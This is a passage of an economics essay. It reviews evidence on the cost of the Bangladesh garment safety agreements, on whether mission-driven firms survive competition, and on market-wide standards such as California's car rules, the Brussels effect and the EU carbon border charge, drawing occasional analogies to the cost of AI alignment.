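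Subcontracting was a way around the standard. A large factory with too many orders often passes some of them to a smaller one that the brand doesn't know about. In a 2015 survey of 479 factories around Dhaka, 32 percent were subcontractors, and nine in ten of those produced at least partly for export. One subcontractor, a workshop with 150 employees that opened three years after Rana Plaza, was sewing sportswear for Italian brands when Barrett and colleagues visited. Its owner had obtained blueprints for a fire-prevention system to join a trade association, but had installed none of the equipment.

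### Conflicting estimates of the economic cost

Three groups of economists have tried to measure what the safety campaign cost factories or workers, and their results seem to conflict.

The most favorable result comes from an experiment in *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (Boudreau, 2024). Boudreau worked with the Alliance's 29 companies to enforce a Bangladeshi law requiring every factory to have a safety committee of workers and managers. Factory owners had fiercely opposed the law. Boudreau randomly chose 41 factories for six months of close monitoring, while another 43 waited about eleven months for the same monitoring. Researchers visited each factory before the monitoring began and again about five and nine months later.

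Monitoring made factories obey the law more fully and improved safety slightly. *Multinational enforcement of labor law* (Boudreau 2021, draft version) reports a gain of 0.14 standard deviations on a safety index, which means about 56 percent of monitored factories would score above the median unmonitored one. The share of workers visiting the factory clinic also fell by about 15 percent, though only 62 factories had usable records.

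Boudreau found no reduction in wages, jobs or productivity. The estimated effect on productivity was slightly positive, and the draft rules out a loss of more than about 4 percent. A loss within that limit could still be as large as some of Greenstone and colleagues' estimates for the Clean Air Act, which ranged from 2.6 to 4.8 percent. But it would be surprising if a committee that meets and inspects the factory for hazards lowered productivity by anything like that much.

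The gains came from factories that were already well managed. Badly managed ones didn't become safer, and their workers grew less satisfied with their jobs, perhaps because the program raised hopes that the committees didn't meet. A threat from customers may do little if a factory's managers don't know how to meet the standard.

The Alliance helped pay for the study, but Boudreau registered the analysis plan in advance. The more important limitation is that factories in both groups supplied Alliance members and were subject to the Alliance's building inspections. The comparison therefore measures the cost of a working safety committee and leaves out the cost of alarms, sprinklers and stronger pillars.

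*Anti-sweatshop activism and the safety-employment tradeoff* (Grier, Mahmood and Powell, 2023) gives the least favorable estimate. It compares Bangladesh with a synthetic control, a combination of other places that together resemble Bangladesh before 2013 but did not have the disaster. By 2016 Bangladesh had 33.3 percent fewer garment factories than the synthetic control, and by 2017 it had 28.3 percent fewer garment workers. In an article for the Independent Institute, Powell argues that safety raised the cost of employing Bangladeshis without making them correspondingly more productive, so buyers moved orders to other countries.

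The jobs missing in these figures are mostly ones that the industry would have added, not ones that workers lost. If Bangladesh had 4 million garment workers in 2017, the estimated reduction of more than a quarter implies that it would otherwise have had about 5.6 million. To reach that number from 4 million in 2013, the industry would have had to grow by almost 9 percent a year. Its growth had averaged 15.5 percent since the early 1980s, but an industry that already employs millions can't keep growing at the pace of a new one.

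The method attributes to the disaster everything that happened after 2013 in Bangladesh but not in the comparison countries, and the safety programs were only part of this. In December 2013 the government raised the minimum wage for garment workers from about \$39 a month to \$68. Even if only a million workers received the full increase, it cost factories about \$350 million a year, at least twice as much as the repairs. Brands also became warier of subcontractors. So a large loss of jobs doesn't mean the safety repairs were expensive.

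The estimate for factories is harder to interpret than the one for jobs. Nobody knows how many factories Bangladesh has, and estimates from around 2016 range from about 4,000 to more than 8,000. The campaign was also meant to close some factories, and government inspectors had shut 513 as unsafe by 2018. Bossavie, Cho and Heath's working paper *The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers* (2020) notes that the number of registered factories fell noticeably after the disaster but total garment employment did not. It suggests that the industry reorganized, which could mean that larger factories took on workers from smaller ones that closed.

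A working paper by Bossavie and colleagues used national labor surveys from 2003 to 2016 to compare garment workers with workers in a weighted mix of other industries. Garment workers' conditions improved by 0.45 standard deviations. Women's wages rose by about 20 percent at first, but by 2016 they were 20 to 25 percent below the level expected from the comparison. Factories appear to have eventually paid for better conditions by cutting women's pay.

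The published version, Bossavie, Cho and Heath (2023), *The effects of international scrutiny on manufacturing workers*, reverses the conclusion about wages. It finds that conditions improved by 0.80 standard deviations and wages rose by about 10 percent. It uses the same surveys and still compares garment workers with other workers before and after the disaster, but it also compares districts that contain most of the export factories with districts that don't. This added comparison can turn an estimated wage loss into a gain.

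| Wage growth after 2013 | Garment workers | Other workers | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Districts with most export factories | 10% | 15% | −5 points |
| Other districts | 5% | 20% | −15 points |

Garment workers fell behind by 5 points in the first row and by 15 points in the other districts, where the brands had little influence. Something else must have been holding down garment wages everywhere, and international scrutiny raised them by 10 points relative to that trend. The newer design is more convincing if the trend would otherwise have been the same in both kinds of district. It could mislead if, for example, scrutiny drove orders from the export districts to workshops elsewhere. Either way, the later losses for women depended on the choice of comparison, so they are no longer good evidence that workers paid for their own safety.

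The three studies conflict less than they seem to, because each covers a different group. Boudreau studied factories that had already survived several years of inspections. Bossavie and colleagues studied people who still worked in the industry, so a woman who lost her job when her factory closed would no longer count as a garment worker. Grier and colleagues accounted for all jobs, including those never created. Safety committees could have cost little and the remaining jobs could have improved while the industry as a whole grew more slowly than it otherwise would have.

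The slower growth matters most for strategy-stealing. If Grier and colleagues are right, Bangladesh's industry survived with a better safety standard but lost ground to its competitors. Their estimate is also the one most likely to reflect other causes, above all the higher minimum wage.

### Whether brands left suppliers with the bill

Factory owners say that the brands demanded safer factories while paying less for clothes, so suppliers bore the cost of the repairs while the brands kept the benefit.

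Anner's evidence on prices supports them. The price of men's and boys' cotton trousers shipped from Bangladesh to the United States fell by 13 percent between 2013 and 2017. Cheaper cotton can't explain this, because from 2015 to 2017 cotton became 22 percent more expensive while the trousers became 11 percent cheaper. The exchange rate can't explain it either, because Bangladesh's currency lost only 3.8 percent of its value and local costs were a small part of the price.

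Anner also surveyed 223 suppliers in 2016 and 2017. Between 2011 and 2016, the average price they received for a garment fell from \$5.03 to \$4.64, and the time they had to fill an order fell from 93 days to 86. Their average margin shrank by 13.3 percent, from about 8.9 percent of revenue to 7.7 percent. Even if the covered factories made only half of the country's exports, the repairs cost them about 6 cents a garment, much less than the 39-cent fall in price.

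The survey asked suppliers to recall 2011 several years later, and it missed those that had closed. The manufacturers' association helped arrange the interviews, and its members had an incentive to complain about prices. But the trouser prices, which come from trade data, fell too.

Interviews confirm that most suppliers got little help. Sarah Ashwin, Naila Kabeer and Rachel Alexander, writing for the London School of Economics, report that none of the 152 factory managers they interviewed had received loans or other help with repairs. The Clean Clothes Campaign, an activist group that witnessed the signing of the Accord, replied that factories had made only 127 requests for financial help, and that 1,645 factories had confirmed plans to pay for their repairs, most with their own money. Alexander answered that some managers hadn't wanted to put complaints about their buyers on record, while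 others found the loans too expensive or the paperwork too difficult. The campaign also thought some brands were giving more help than official reports showed.

So suppliers did bear most of the cost of the repairs, but the agreements didn't necessarily cause the fall in prices. Brands were already using their bargaining power before the agreements required safety improvements. Bangladeshi trouser prices had been falling since well before the agreements, by 41 percent between 2000 and 2014 according to a study that Barrett and colleagues cite, and clothing prices also fell in other exporting countries.

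Suppliers would probably have struggled to recover the cost even from less powerful buyers. A fire alarm is a fixed cost, and competitors in Vietnam and Cambodia hadn't had to buy one, so suppliers in any industry would be able to pass on little of the cost. A clause requiring brands to make repairs affordable could have changed this, but the unions tested it in only two cases.

The factories benefited too. Members of both groups had promised to keep buying from Bangladesh when the industry feared that they would leave. Managers described compliance as almost a license to export, and some now saw safety as a selling point. In 2016 Rubana Huq, who ran one of the country's largest garment manufacturers, wrote, "Just pay us more, and we will be fine." She wanted another 15 to 20 cents a garment, which would have covered the repairs two or three times over.

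### Inspections and labor law since 2018

The Alliance closed at the end of 2018, and 22 of its members joined a successor called Nirapon. The Accord's first term ended the same year. Only about 55 percent of its brands had signed up for the next term by March 2018, but these were the larger brands, and they bought from 79 percent of the Accord's factories. The Bangladeshi government and the manufacturers' association wanted the foreigners to leave, and a court case threatened to close the Accord's office in Dhaka.

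Under the resulting compromise, a new local body, the RMG (ready-made garment) Sustainability Council, took over the inspections in June 2020. According to Textile Focus, manufacturers, brands and unions govern it together, so the factory owners now help to run the body that inspects them. The brands are still bound by their contract with the unions, which became the International Accord in 2021 and later expanded to Pakistan. In 2023 the brands and unions renewed it for three years, with an automatic extension for another three. It now covers 300 brands, more than ever before, which buy about \$26 billion of goods a year from more than 2,000 factories in Bangladesh and Pakistan.

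The agreement has lasted 13 years despite competition among brands, but expensive repairs remain slow. According to the RMG Sustainability Council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026), factories in Bangladesh had corrected 81 percent of 156,325 problems by June 2026. The figure was 92 percent for electrical problems but only 55 percent for fire alarms and 52 percent for sprinklers and other fire suppression systems. Boiler inspections are newer, and inspectors had confirmed repairs for only 13 percent of the problems they found. These rates can't be compared directly with those from 2018, because the method has changed and inspectors keep adding factories and problems to the list.

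More factories have finished their original lists, though. The RMG Sustainability Council's *Monthly Report November 2025* (2026) counts 655 of 1,881, or 35 percent, compared with the Accord's 8 percent in 2018. Another 341 factories had fallen behind and were at one of the first two stages of the warning process, and three more reached the third stage that month.

The council's attempt to go beyond safety has met more resistance. In late 2025 it announced that it would also handle complaints about wages, union rights, child labor and discrimination, starting with 1,185 factories. The Financial Express' *BGMEA, RSC at odds over expansion* (2025) reports that the manufacturers' association told its members not to respond. The head of the knitwear makers' association, who sits on the council's board, said the industry couldn't afford the extra cost at the prices buyers were paying. Just Style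 reported a plan to extend the broader complaints system to all covered factories from May 2026.

Bangladeshi law has also moved in this direction. On April 9, 2026, parliament passed a labor bill that makes it easier to form a union and, according to the news agency UNB (2026), bans employers from blacklisting workers or retaliating against those who complain. Just Style (2026) reports that a union previously needed the support of 20 percent of a company's workforce, but now needs a fixed number of members set according to the company's size. The requirement falls from 60 members to 20 at a factory with 300 workers, and from 1,000 to 400 at one with 5,000. Unions can improve safety by helping workers refuse orders like the one that sent workers back into Rana Plaza.

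Employers won some changes before the bill passed. Prothom Alo's *3 unions can be formed in a factory* (2026) reports that an earlier decree had allowed five unions in a workplace and that parliament cut the number to three. The International Trade Union Confederation took Bangladesh off its list of the ten worst countries for workers in 2026, but the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre notes that the country remains in the lowest rating category.

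A law covers subcontractors and factories that sell to Russia, which the Accord couldn't control, but it works only if the government enforces it. Even the minimum wage, which is much easier to check than the strength of a pillar, remains in dispute. In Dhaka Tribune's *Questions persist over labour law enforcement, fairness* (2026), the head of the knitwear makers' association says that some factories can't pay it in full because of the prices buyers pay. Moshrefa Mishu, a garment workers' leader, replies that employers aren't telling the truth about wages.

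## How companies with a social mission fare against ordinary rivals

Bangladeshi factory owners bought fire alarms to avoid losing customers, but a mission-driven firm takes on such costs voluntarily. The costs are easier to bear if customers pay extra, workers accept lower wages or investors accept lower returns. The firm also needs owners who are willing to keep paying, and several well-known companies have found it harder to keep such owners than to keep their customers.

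### What each legal form protects

A nonprofit can earn more than it spends, but it has no owners to pay the surplus to. In a worker cooperative, the employees own the firm and usually have one vote each. A benefit corporation has ordinary shareholders, but its directors must weigh a social purpose against the shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic and OpenAI use Delaware's version of this form. People often confuse benefit corporations with certified B Corps, but B Corp certification is a private label that a company can drop. In a foundation-owned company, such as the brewer Carlsberg, a foundation holds enough votes to control an otherwise ordinary business.

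| Legal form | What the law protects | Against investors | Against a buyer of the company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nonprofit | Use of its assets for a charitable purpose | Strong, because it has no shareholders | Fairly strong, because the proceeds of a sale must go to charity |
| Worker cooperative | The workers' control | Strong while only workers can vote | Depends on the members, who may be able to vote for a sale |
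| Benefit corporation | The directors' freedom to give up some profit | Weak, because shareholders can replace the directors | Limited, because directors can refuse a high bid but shareholders elect the directors |
| Foundation-owned company | The foundation's control and stated purpose | Strong, because other shareholders can't outvote it | Strong unless the foundation decides to sell |

None of these forms protects a firm from its customers, who can buy from a cheaper rival. The purpose the law protects also may not be the standard outsiders care about. For example, if the workers owned the tannery, they could vote to dump its waste in the river.

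### Whether customers pay extra

Some of the best evidence on customers comes from coffee. The Fair Trade label guarantees farmers a minimum price and prohibits forced and child labor. Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira (2015), in *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade*, ran two experiments in 26 stores of an American grocery chain in 2008 and 2009, using the chain's two best-selling Fair Trade coffees. In one, each store displayed the Fair Trade label for four weeks and a similar label with only the brand name for another four, in random order. Prices stayed the same, and sales were about 10 percent higher with the Fair Trade label.

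Shoppers' response to discounts gives a rough estimate of what the label was worth to them. A 1 percent price cut raised the chain's coffee sales by about 4 percent, so a 10 percent rise would take a 2.5 percent cut, or about 29 cents on a pound costing \$11.50. Fair Trade buyers paid farmers about 20 cents a pound above the market price. The label may therefore have come close to paying for itself, although this comparison leaves out certification costs and the weight beans lose in roasting.

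The other experiment raised the price of both coffees by \$1 a pound, with a sign explaining that the higher price supported Fair Trade. Sales of the more expensive coffee, a French roast that normally cost \$11.99, rose by 2 percent, though the estimate is consistent with anything from a 13 percent fall to an 18 percent rise. A typical coffee in these stores would lose a third of its sales after such an increase, which is much more than even a 13 percent fall. Sales of the cheaper coffee, a blend that normally cost \$10.99, fell by about 30 percent. Many of its buyers seem to have switched to the only coffee still selling for \$10.99.

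So some shoppers would pay five times what the farmers received, while others wouldn't pay an extra dollar, though we can't tell from the experiment whether they would have paid 20 cents. People also say they would pay more than they actually do. In a 2006 survey, over 75 percent of American coffee buyers said they would pay at least 50 cents more per pound for Fair Trade, yet it accounted for only about 3 percent of retail coffee sales. Hainmueller and Hiscox (2015), in *The Socially Conscious Consumer*, describe the same gap for clothing: people say they care deeply about sweatshops, but the market for ethically labeled goods is small.

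Customers can reward a firm for meeting an ethical standard only if they can tell that it does. They can't tell from a product's taste whether the farmer got a fair price, and a firm that paid farmers nothing extra could still claim on its packaging that it paid fairly. Hainmueller and colleagues note that certification by an independent organization reduces this problem.

### Whether workers accept lower pay

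Burbano (2016) tested whether workers accept lower pay from a socially responsible employer in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*. She recruited people for short jobs on two online marketplaces and told some of them about the employer's social responsibility. In one experiment, those workers asked for slightly less pay on average. The effect was significant among the best performers, who gave up the extra pay they would otherwise have demanded. In the other experiment, the workers who were told bid 44 percent less.

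A 44 percent pay cut would save a typical American manufacturer about 7 percent of its revenue, which is more than regulated plants lost under the Clean Air Act and enough to cover the cost of almost any standard. But a freelancer bidding for a small job has less at stake than someone who needs a salary to pay the rent, and the first experiment suggests that the average saving could be close to zero.

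Columbia Business School's account of the research suggests that workers took social responsibility as a sign that the employer would treat them well. If so, part of the saving on wages depends on the employer doing so, which may cost money. A firm whose mission was to pay high wages couldn't fund it through lower wages.

### Whether investors accept lower returns

A responsible firm would also have lower costs if investors accepted a smaller return. In *The price of sin*, Hong and Kacperczyk (2009) looked at whether investors demand a higher return on "sin stocks", the shares of American alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies. Pension funds and universities tend to avoid these stocks because outsiders can see their holdings. Institutions held about 23 percent of the shares in sin companies, compared with 28 percent in similar companies.

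Sin stocks had fewer willing buyers, so they were 15 to 20 percent cheaper relative to measures such as book value. Between 1965 and 2006 they earned 0.26 to 0.29 percentage points a month more than comparable stocks, or about 3 points a year. A higher return for shareholders means the company has to give up more of its future profit for each dollar it raises.

Sin stocks may not earn high returns because investors shun them. Blitz and Fabozzi (2017), in *Sin Stocks Revisited*, found that their returns match those expected of any companies that are as profitable and invest as cautiously. Such patterns usually fade after publication, but Han, Li and Onishchenko (2021), in *Shunned Stocks and Market States*, found that the high returns persisted in newer data. That persistence alone doesn't show what causes them.

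Even if investors do penalize sin stocks such as brewers, they do so because of what the companies sell. All brewers sell alcohol, so the penalty gives a brewer that treats its workers well no advantage over one that doesn't. To reward a firm for keeping a costly standard for how it operates, investors would have to distinguish between companies in the same industry.

In *The Impact of Impact Investing*, Berk and van Binsbergen (2025) calculate how much a company's cost of capital changes when ethical investors sell its shares. The change depends on how much money those investors control, how many companies they avoid and how closely the avoided shares move with the rest of the market. Ethical investors hold less than 2 percent of American stock market wealth and avoid about a quarter of companies. The avoided shares are such close substitutes for the others that other investors need very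 little inducement to buy what the ethical ones sell.

The resulting change is 0.0044 percentage points, or \$4,400 a year on a \$100 million factory. In an interview with Stanford Graduate School of Business, Berk says the change would be only 0.08 points, or \$80,000 a year on the same factory, even under a trade group's much higher estimate of ethical investment. Ethical investors would need over 80 percent of the market to have a significant effect. These estimates make it harder to believe that shunning alone explains the extra 3 points a year that investors earn on sin stocks.

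Managers seem to believe the effect is larger. *Climate Capitalists* (Oh, Huber and Gormsen, 2025) uses companies' own estimates of their cost of capital and finds that green firms have put theirs about 1 percentage point lower since 2016. That would be worth \$1 million a year on the \$100 million factory. Companies invest according to the return they think investors require, so this belief could expand green production even if it is mistaken. But if it is mistaken, shareholders will eventually earn less than they wanted and may look for new managers.

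Berk and van Binsbergen think ethical investors would achieve more by buying shares and voting them, though investors who care only about returns can do the same.

### How long mission-driven firms survive

The economist Gabriel Burdín used social security records to follow worker cooperatives and conventional firms in Uruguay from January 1997 to July 2009. In any given period, a cooperative was 29 percent less likely to close than a comparable conventional firm.

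Cooperatives are rare, however, and workers often struggle to raise the money to start one. The few that open may therefore have better prospects than the average new business. Members may also agree to cut their own pay in a recession to save their jobs, which can help a cooperative survive but has little to do with ethics.

Foundation-owned companies also do well against ordinary ones. Steen Thomsen, a Danish economist, studied Denmark's 300 largest companies from 1982 to 1992 and found that the foundation-owned ones were about as profitable as the others and grew about as fast. He and his colleagues later found that Danish foundation-owned companies survive longer. But founders usually hand over a business to a foundation after it has already succeeded, which gives these companies a head start in any comparison of survival.

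Many foundation-owned companies bear no extra cost of production. Suppose two tanneries each make \$100,000 a year in profit. One pays it to shareholders, and the other is owned by a foundation that gives it to schools. Their hides cost the same to make, so the charitable tannery is at no disadvantage. A tannery that treats its waste water pays more for every hide, and a developer whose aligned AI system needs extra computing power for each answer is in the same position. The success of companies that give their profits away is therefore weak evidence about whether a developer can bear an alignment tax.

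Nonprofit hospitals are a better comparison because their mission affects the services they provide. Some, such as emergency psychiatric care, tend to lose money, while others, such as open-heart surgery, tend to be profitable. Jill Horwitz and Austin Nichols found that American nonprofit hospitals were more likely to offer profitable services and less likely to offer unprofitable ones where for-profit hospitals had a larger share of the market. Mark Duggan studied a change in public funding in California that made poor patients more profitable to treat. Nonprofits responded more strongly to this incentive in areas with many for-profit hospitals.

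These results fit Dewatripont and Tirole's prediction that ethical firms imitate their rivals when they are close to breaking even. For-profit chains may also have chosen places where nonprofits already behaved commercially, but that would less easily explain the different responses to the same change in funding.

### Companies that survived while people fought over the mission

Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, was a certified B Corp when it went public in 2015. In 2017, investors unhappy with its costs and slow growth pressed for changes. The board replaced the chief executive, and the company cut more than a fifth of its staff. Etsy also let its certification lapse rather than become a benefit corporation, which was a condition of keeping it.

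Etsy's revenue then rose from \$441 million in 2017 to \$2.3 billion in 2021, helped by the pandemic. Although it had promised to support small sellers, it nearly doubled the fee it charged them on each sale, from 3.5 percent to 5 percent in 2018 and then to 6.5 percent in 2022, when thousands of sellers went on strike. It kept some of its social aims, and in 2019 it began paying to offset the carbon emissions from shipping.

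Danone, the French food company, had more legal protection. In 2020 its shareholders voted, by about 99 percent, to make it an *entreprise à mission*, a French legal status that writes social and environmental goals into a company's charter. Its shares had lagged those of rivals such as Nestlé, and in March 2021, after pressure from activist funds, the board removed Emmanuel Faber, the chairman and chief executive who had championed the change. Danone kept the status and the goals in its charter after his removal.

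In both cases, investors complained mainly about financial results. Even when a company could survive with its mission, the mission can be vulnerable because shareholders think they could earn more without it.

When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the ice cream maker relied on a merger agreement that let it keep an independent board and its social mission. According to *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism* (Stempel, 2026), the relationship began to deteriorate in 2021, when Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Ben & Jerry's later sued, alleging that Unilever had censored its statements on Gaza and Donald Trump and removed a chief executive who supported its activism. Unilever denied the censorship and said that the chief executive had resigned voluntarily.

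Unilever spun off its ice cream business as the Magnum Ice Cream Company in December 2025. That month Anuradha Mittal, who chaired Ben & Jerry's independent board, was forced out. Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026) reports that Magnum accuses Mittal of abusive conduct. Mittal is suing Unilever and Magnum for defamation.

Ben & Jerry's charitable foundation lost its funding in April 2025 and its offices in July 2026. It will suspend operations at the end of 2026 unless it wins in court. According to Reuters' *Ben & Jerry's Foundation may suspend operations after funding cut* (2026), an audit backed by Unilever found weaknesses in the foundation's governance and financial controls, which the foundation disputes.

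In August 2026 a federal judge dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth. As Stempel reports, the judge ruled that the merger agreement gave neither the foundation nor the independent directors a right to sue on the company's behalf. The directors can still challenge new rules on who may join the board and pursue some missed payments. (The Bangladesh Accord avoided this weakness by giving unions their own right to take brands to arbitration.)

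Days later, the company named three new directors to the board that oversees the mission and signaled that it would replace the foundation. Wells-Spackman (2026) reports in *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* that co-founder Ben Cohen considers the appointments improper. The company says the appointments provide the governance the merger agreement calls for.

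Meanwhile, Ben & Jerry's has grown 9 percent so far this year and has revenue of more than \$1 billion, according to Brady (2026) in *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner*. This growth doesn't show whether the dispute has helped or hurt, since total revenue at Magnum, its owner, rose by more than 12 percent in the latest quarter, during a long European summer (Neerman, 2026, *Long summer boosts sales at Magnum*).

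Ben & Jerry's also continues parts of its mission, including fair trade sourcing and support for refugees in Britain. The Straits Times' *Ben & Jerry's co-founder says brand being 'destroyed' by Magnum* (2026) reports Cohen's complaint that Magnum stops the brand from criticizing Trump, while Magnum calls the brand a "bold voice for social justice". The dispute is mostly about who controls the brand's political speech, and much less about paying more for ingredients.

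Patagonia's owners tried to prevent such a fight. In 2022 Yvon Chouinard, who founded the outdoor clothing company, and his family gave away the business, which was worth about \$3 billion. The voting shares, 2 percent of the total, went to a trust created to protect the company's values. The trust won't sell them, so an activist fund can't buy votes. The other 98 percent went to a nonprofit that spends Patagonia's spare profits, expected to be about \$100 million a year, on environmental causes.

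This arrangement required a family willing to give up \$3 billion, and it has lasted only four years. It also limits Patagonia's ability to raise money for growth, because new investors can't have a say in how the company is run. That restriction would hurt an AI developer that needs billions of dollars for computing power more than it hurts a clothing company.

### Missing failures and small niches

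Famous examples make ethical firms look more successful than they are, because few people remember the ones that closed. Burdín's study largely avoids this problem because it includes firms that failed. But even complete records of closures would count Etsy as a survivor, although it gave up its B Corp certification in 2017.

Suppose 100 mission-driven firms open. Over twenty years, 40 close, 20 stay open but drop the mission, and 40 stay open and keep it. Someone who looked only at the firms that are still mission-driven would find 40 successes and no failures. Business records would give a survival rate of 60 percent. The hopeful argument depends on the share of firms that survive with their mission intact, which is 40 percent, and that figure doesn't measure how much of the market those firms hold.

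Many ethical firms occupy small niches, as Fair Trade coffee did. Some mission-driven organizations are much larger, but they usually have other advantages. Nonprofits run about half of American hospitals, with the help of tax exemptions and donations. Novo Nordisk, a foundation-controlled drug company, has patents, and Carlsberg has famous brands. Their size is therefore weak evidence that ethical firms can survive real competition.

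A cheap standard can spread beyond its niche. Hainmueller and colleagues list Walmart, McDonald's and Dunkin' Donuts among the companies selling Fair Trade coffee, and most of the largest American coffee retailers charged no more for it than for similar coffee. Certification added so little to the cost of the finished product that sellers could absorb it. The experiment suggests that if certification had added \$1 a pound, a store that passed on the cost would have kept most buyers of its French roast but lost nearly a third of its sales of the cheaper blend.

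## Rules that bind everyone who sells in a market

A store that paid coffee farmers an extra \$1 a pound would lose far fewer customers if every other store had to pay it too. A government can make everyone who sells in its market bear such a cost by holding domestic producers to a standard and banning or taxing imports that don't meet it. The Bangladesh Accord also threatened producers with lost sales, but private buyers made the threat.

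How easily officials can enforce such a rule depends on whether it covers the product itself or how the product is made. An inspector can check a product standard at the border, for example by measuring the lead in a toy's paint. A breach of a process standard, such as a ban on child labor, may leave no trace in the product. Lead from a recycler that poisons its neighbors is identical to lead from a clean one, so the inspector needs to know what happened in a distant factory. Rules for AI could take either form. A regulator can test how a finished system behaves, but may have to inspect the developer to learn how it trained the system.

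### How California's car rules spread

Car exhaust is easy to test, and California began limiting it before the federal government did. Congress let the state keep its stricter limits and later let other states adopt them instead of the federal ones. According to the consultancy MJB&A (2018), the northeastern states pledged in 1991 to adopt California's new program for low-emission vehicles.

The political scientist David Vogel described this pattern in *Trading Up* (1995), and it became known as the California effect. In his account, firms that already met a strict standard in one place lobbied for similar rules elsewhere. German carmakers, for instance, fitted catalytic converters to the cars they sold in America, and they supported strict limits in Europe that would burden their French and Italian rivals more. People often take the term to mean that carmakers built every car to California's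 standard because one design was cheaper than two, but *Cost-Based California Effects* (Frankenreiter 2022) points out that Vogel didn't argue this.

A firm that has paid to meet a standard thus has a selfish reason to want its rivals to pay too. *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* finds a related pattern, in which developing countries that export cars to countries with strict emission standards tend to have stricter standards themselves. Their strict standards could partly explain the exports, since a country with strict rules already makes cars it can sell in strict markets.

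### When firms apply one country's rule everywhere

A bolder theory holds that one large market can change what firms do worldwide even if no other government copies its laws. The legal scholar Anu Bradford argued this about the European Union in *The Brussels Effect* (2012). In her account, the market must be too large for firms to abandon, and its officials must be able to write and enforce rules. The rules must be stricter than those elsewhere, or firms would have nothing to change. They must also target buyers who can't move away, such as shoppers, rather than investors, who can take their money to another country. Finally, splitting production by market must cost firms more than meeting the strict rule everywhere.

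Whether a company makes a separate version for a strict market depends partly on how much the standard costs to meet. Suppose a phone maker sells 50 million phones a year in a strict market and 150 million elsewhere, and making a second version would cost \$200 million a year. If the standard adds \$1 to the cost of each phone, applying it to the phones sold elsewhere costs \$150 million a year, so the company makes one version. If the standard adds \$2, that cost rises to \$300 million, so the company makes two. Expensive standards are therefore less likely to spread this way. A company that makes only the strict version still bears a cost that local competitors avoid by ignoring the standard.

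Bradford's conditions held for phone chargers. In 2022 the EU required new phones to have a USB-C charging port by the end of 2024. Apple had opposed the rule, but the iPhones it released in September 2023 had USB-C ports worldwide. Europe was too big a market to leave, and two designs would have complicated manufacturing and accessories. But the rule was cheap to follow, and Apple had already put USB-C on its laptops and most of its tablets, so it might have switched anyway.

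Software is easier to vary by market. When another EU law required Apple to allow rival app stores, the company allowed them on iPhones in 2024, but only for users in the EU.

Privacy rules provide a larger test. Google and Facebook responded to the GDPR in 2018 with changes that applied to users everywhere, which was consistent with the Brussels effect. To see whether other companies did the same, Frankenreiter followed the privacy policies of 693 websites from November 2017 to October 2019. Many American services rewrote their policies, but only a small minority adopted GDPR-compliant policies worldwide. Most services that changed their policies for the GDPR limited at least some of the new protections to Europeans.

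A privacy policy is an imperfect guide to what a company does with data, and other evidence is more favorable to Bradford. In a different sample, 75 percent of firms used the same policy for their American and European websites, apparently because following different standards internally was costly. The two findings may be compatible, since a single policy can promise some rights only to Europeans. An AI developer could likewise offer a stricter version of its system in one country than in another.

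### The European carbon border charge

The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism regulates imports according to how they were produced. It charges importers for the carbon dioxide that foreign factories emitted in making steel, aluminum, cement, fertilizer and hydrogen, and for emissions from generating imported electricity. It is gradually replacing the free allowances that protected European producers from carbon leakage.

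EUROMETAL's *European Commission provides critical CBAM cost component* gives a formula for the charge on a tonne of steel, which amounts to

$$(E - \phi B)P - C.$$

Here $E$ is the carbon dioxide emitted in making the steel, $B$ is a benchmark for that product, $P$ is the carbon price and $C$ is any carbon price the producer has already paid abroad. The factor $\phi$ matches the free allowances that European producers still receive, and falls from 0.975 in 2026 to zero in 2034. Balkan Green Energy News (2026) reports that $P$ was €75.36 for the first quarter of 2026.

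Suppose a foreign mill emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, the benchmark is 1.4 and the mill pays no carbon price at home. The importer owes about €48 per tonne of steel in 2026 and, at the same carbon price, about €151 in 2034. A European mill with the same emissions bears the same cost, because it has to buy the same number of allowances. If steel sells for €700 a tonne, the charge rises from about 7 percent of revenue to about 22 percent. The 2034 figure is far more than the 4.8 percent that American air rules cost polluting plants, so the charge will test whether a border rule can sustain a very expensive standard.

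EU officials can't measure a Chinese steelworks' emissions themselves, so accredited inspectors visit the factory. An importer without verified figures has to use default values. In *A guide to the EU CBAM*, written for the think tank Sandbag, Neder (2026) calculates that a firm exporting less than 550 tonnes of flat steel a year may save money by using the default values. The EU has also exempted small importers. According to ESG Today's *EU Parliament, Council Agree to Remove 90% of Companies from CBAM*, the exemption applies to 90 percent of importers, but the rule still covers 99 percent of emissions.

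The paying phase of the EU's carbon border charge (CBAM) began in January 2026, but importers can't buy certificates until February 1, 2027, according to Silva (2026), in *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable*. They must hand in certificates for their 2026 imports by September 30, 2027, and the legal news site Mondaq reports a penalty of €100 for each tonne of emissions left uncovered. A consultant at EY says the European and British border charges are already changing steel trade, but good evidence on their effects will take longer.

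Exporters can reduce the charge by sending Europe only the cleanest goods, which officials call resource shuffling. Neder estimates that by 2034 Chinese exporters' current sales to the EU would incur fees of €1,385 million a year, or about €124 a tonne, if the goods had average Chinese emissions. If China sent only its cleanest goods, the fees would fall to €303 million, or about €27 a tonne. Exporters would then make a net gain of €147 million, because European prices would rise to cover carbon costs that the exporters mostly avoided.

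Such shuffling would be easy for Chinese steelmakers, since the flat steel that China sells to Europe under the charge is only 0.8 percent of its production. They could supply Europe from their cleanest mills and everybody else from the others, without making any mill cleaner. This resembles making separate versions of a product, except that the company sorts its factories instead of changing its design. Neder's figures are modelled estimates of how much the loophole could be worth, and they don't measure how much exporters use it.

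Firms can also avoid the charge by turning the steel, before shipping it, into a simple product that the rule doesn't cover. On December 1, 2026, negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament agreed to close part of this gap. Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026) reports that the charge will cover another 417 products from January 2028, if both institutions formally adopt the deal. The deal also gives the European Commission more power to act against resource shuffling.

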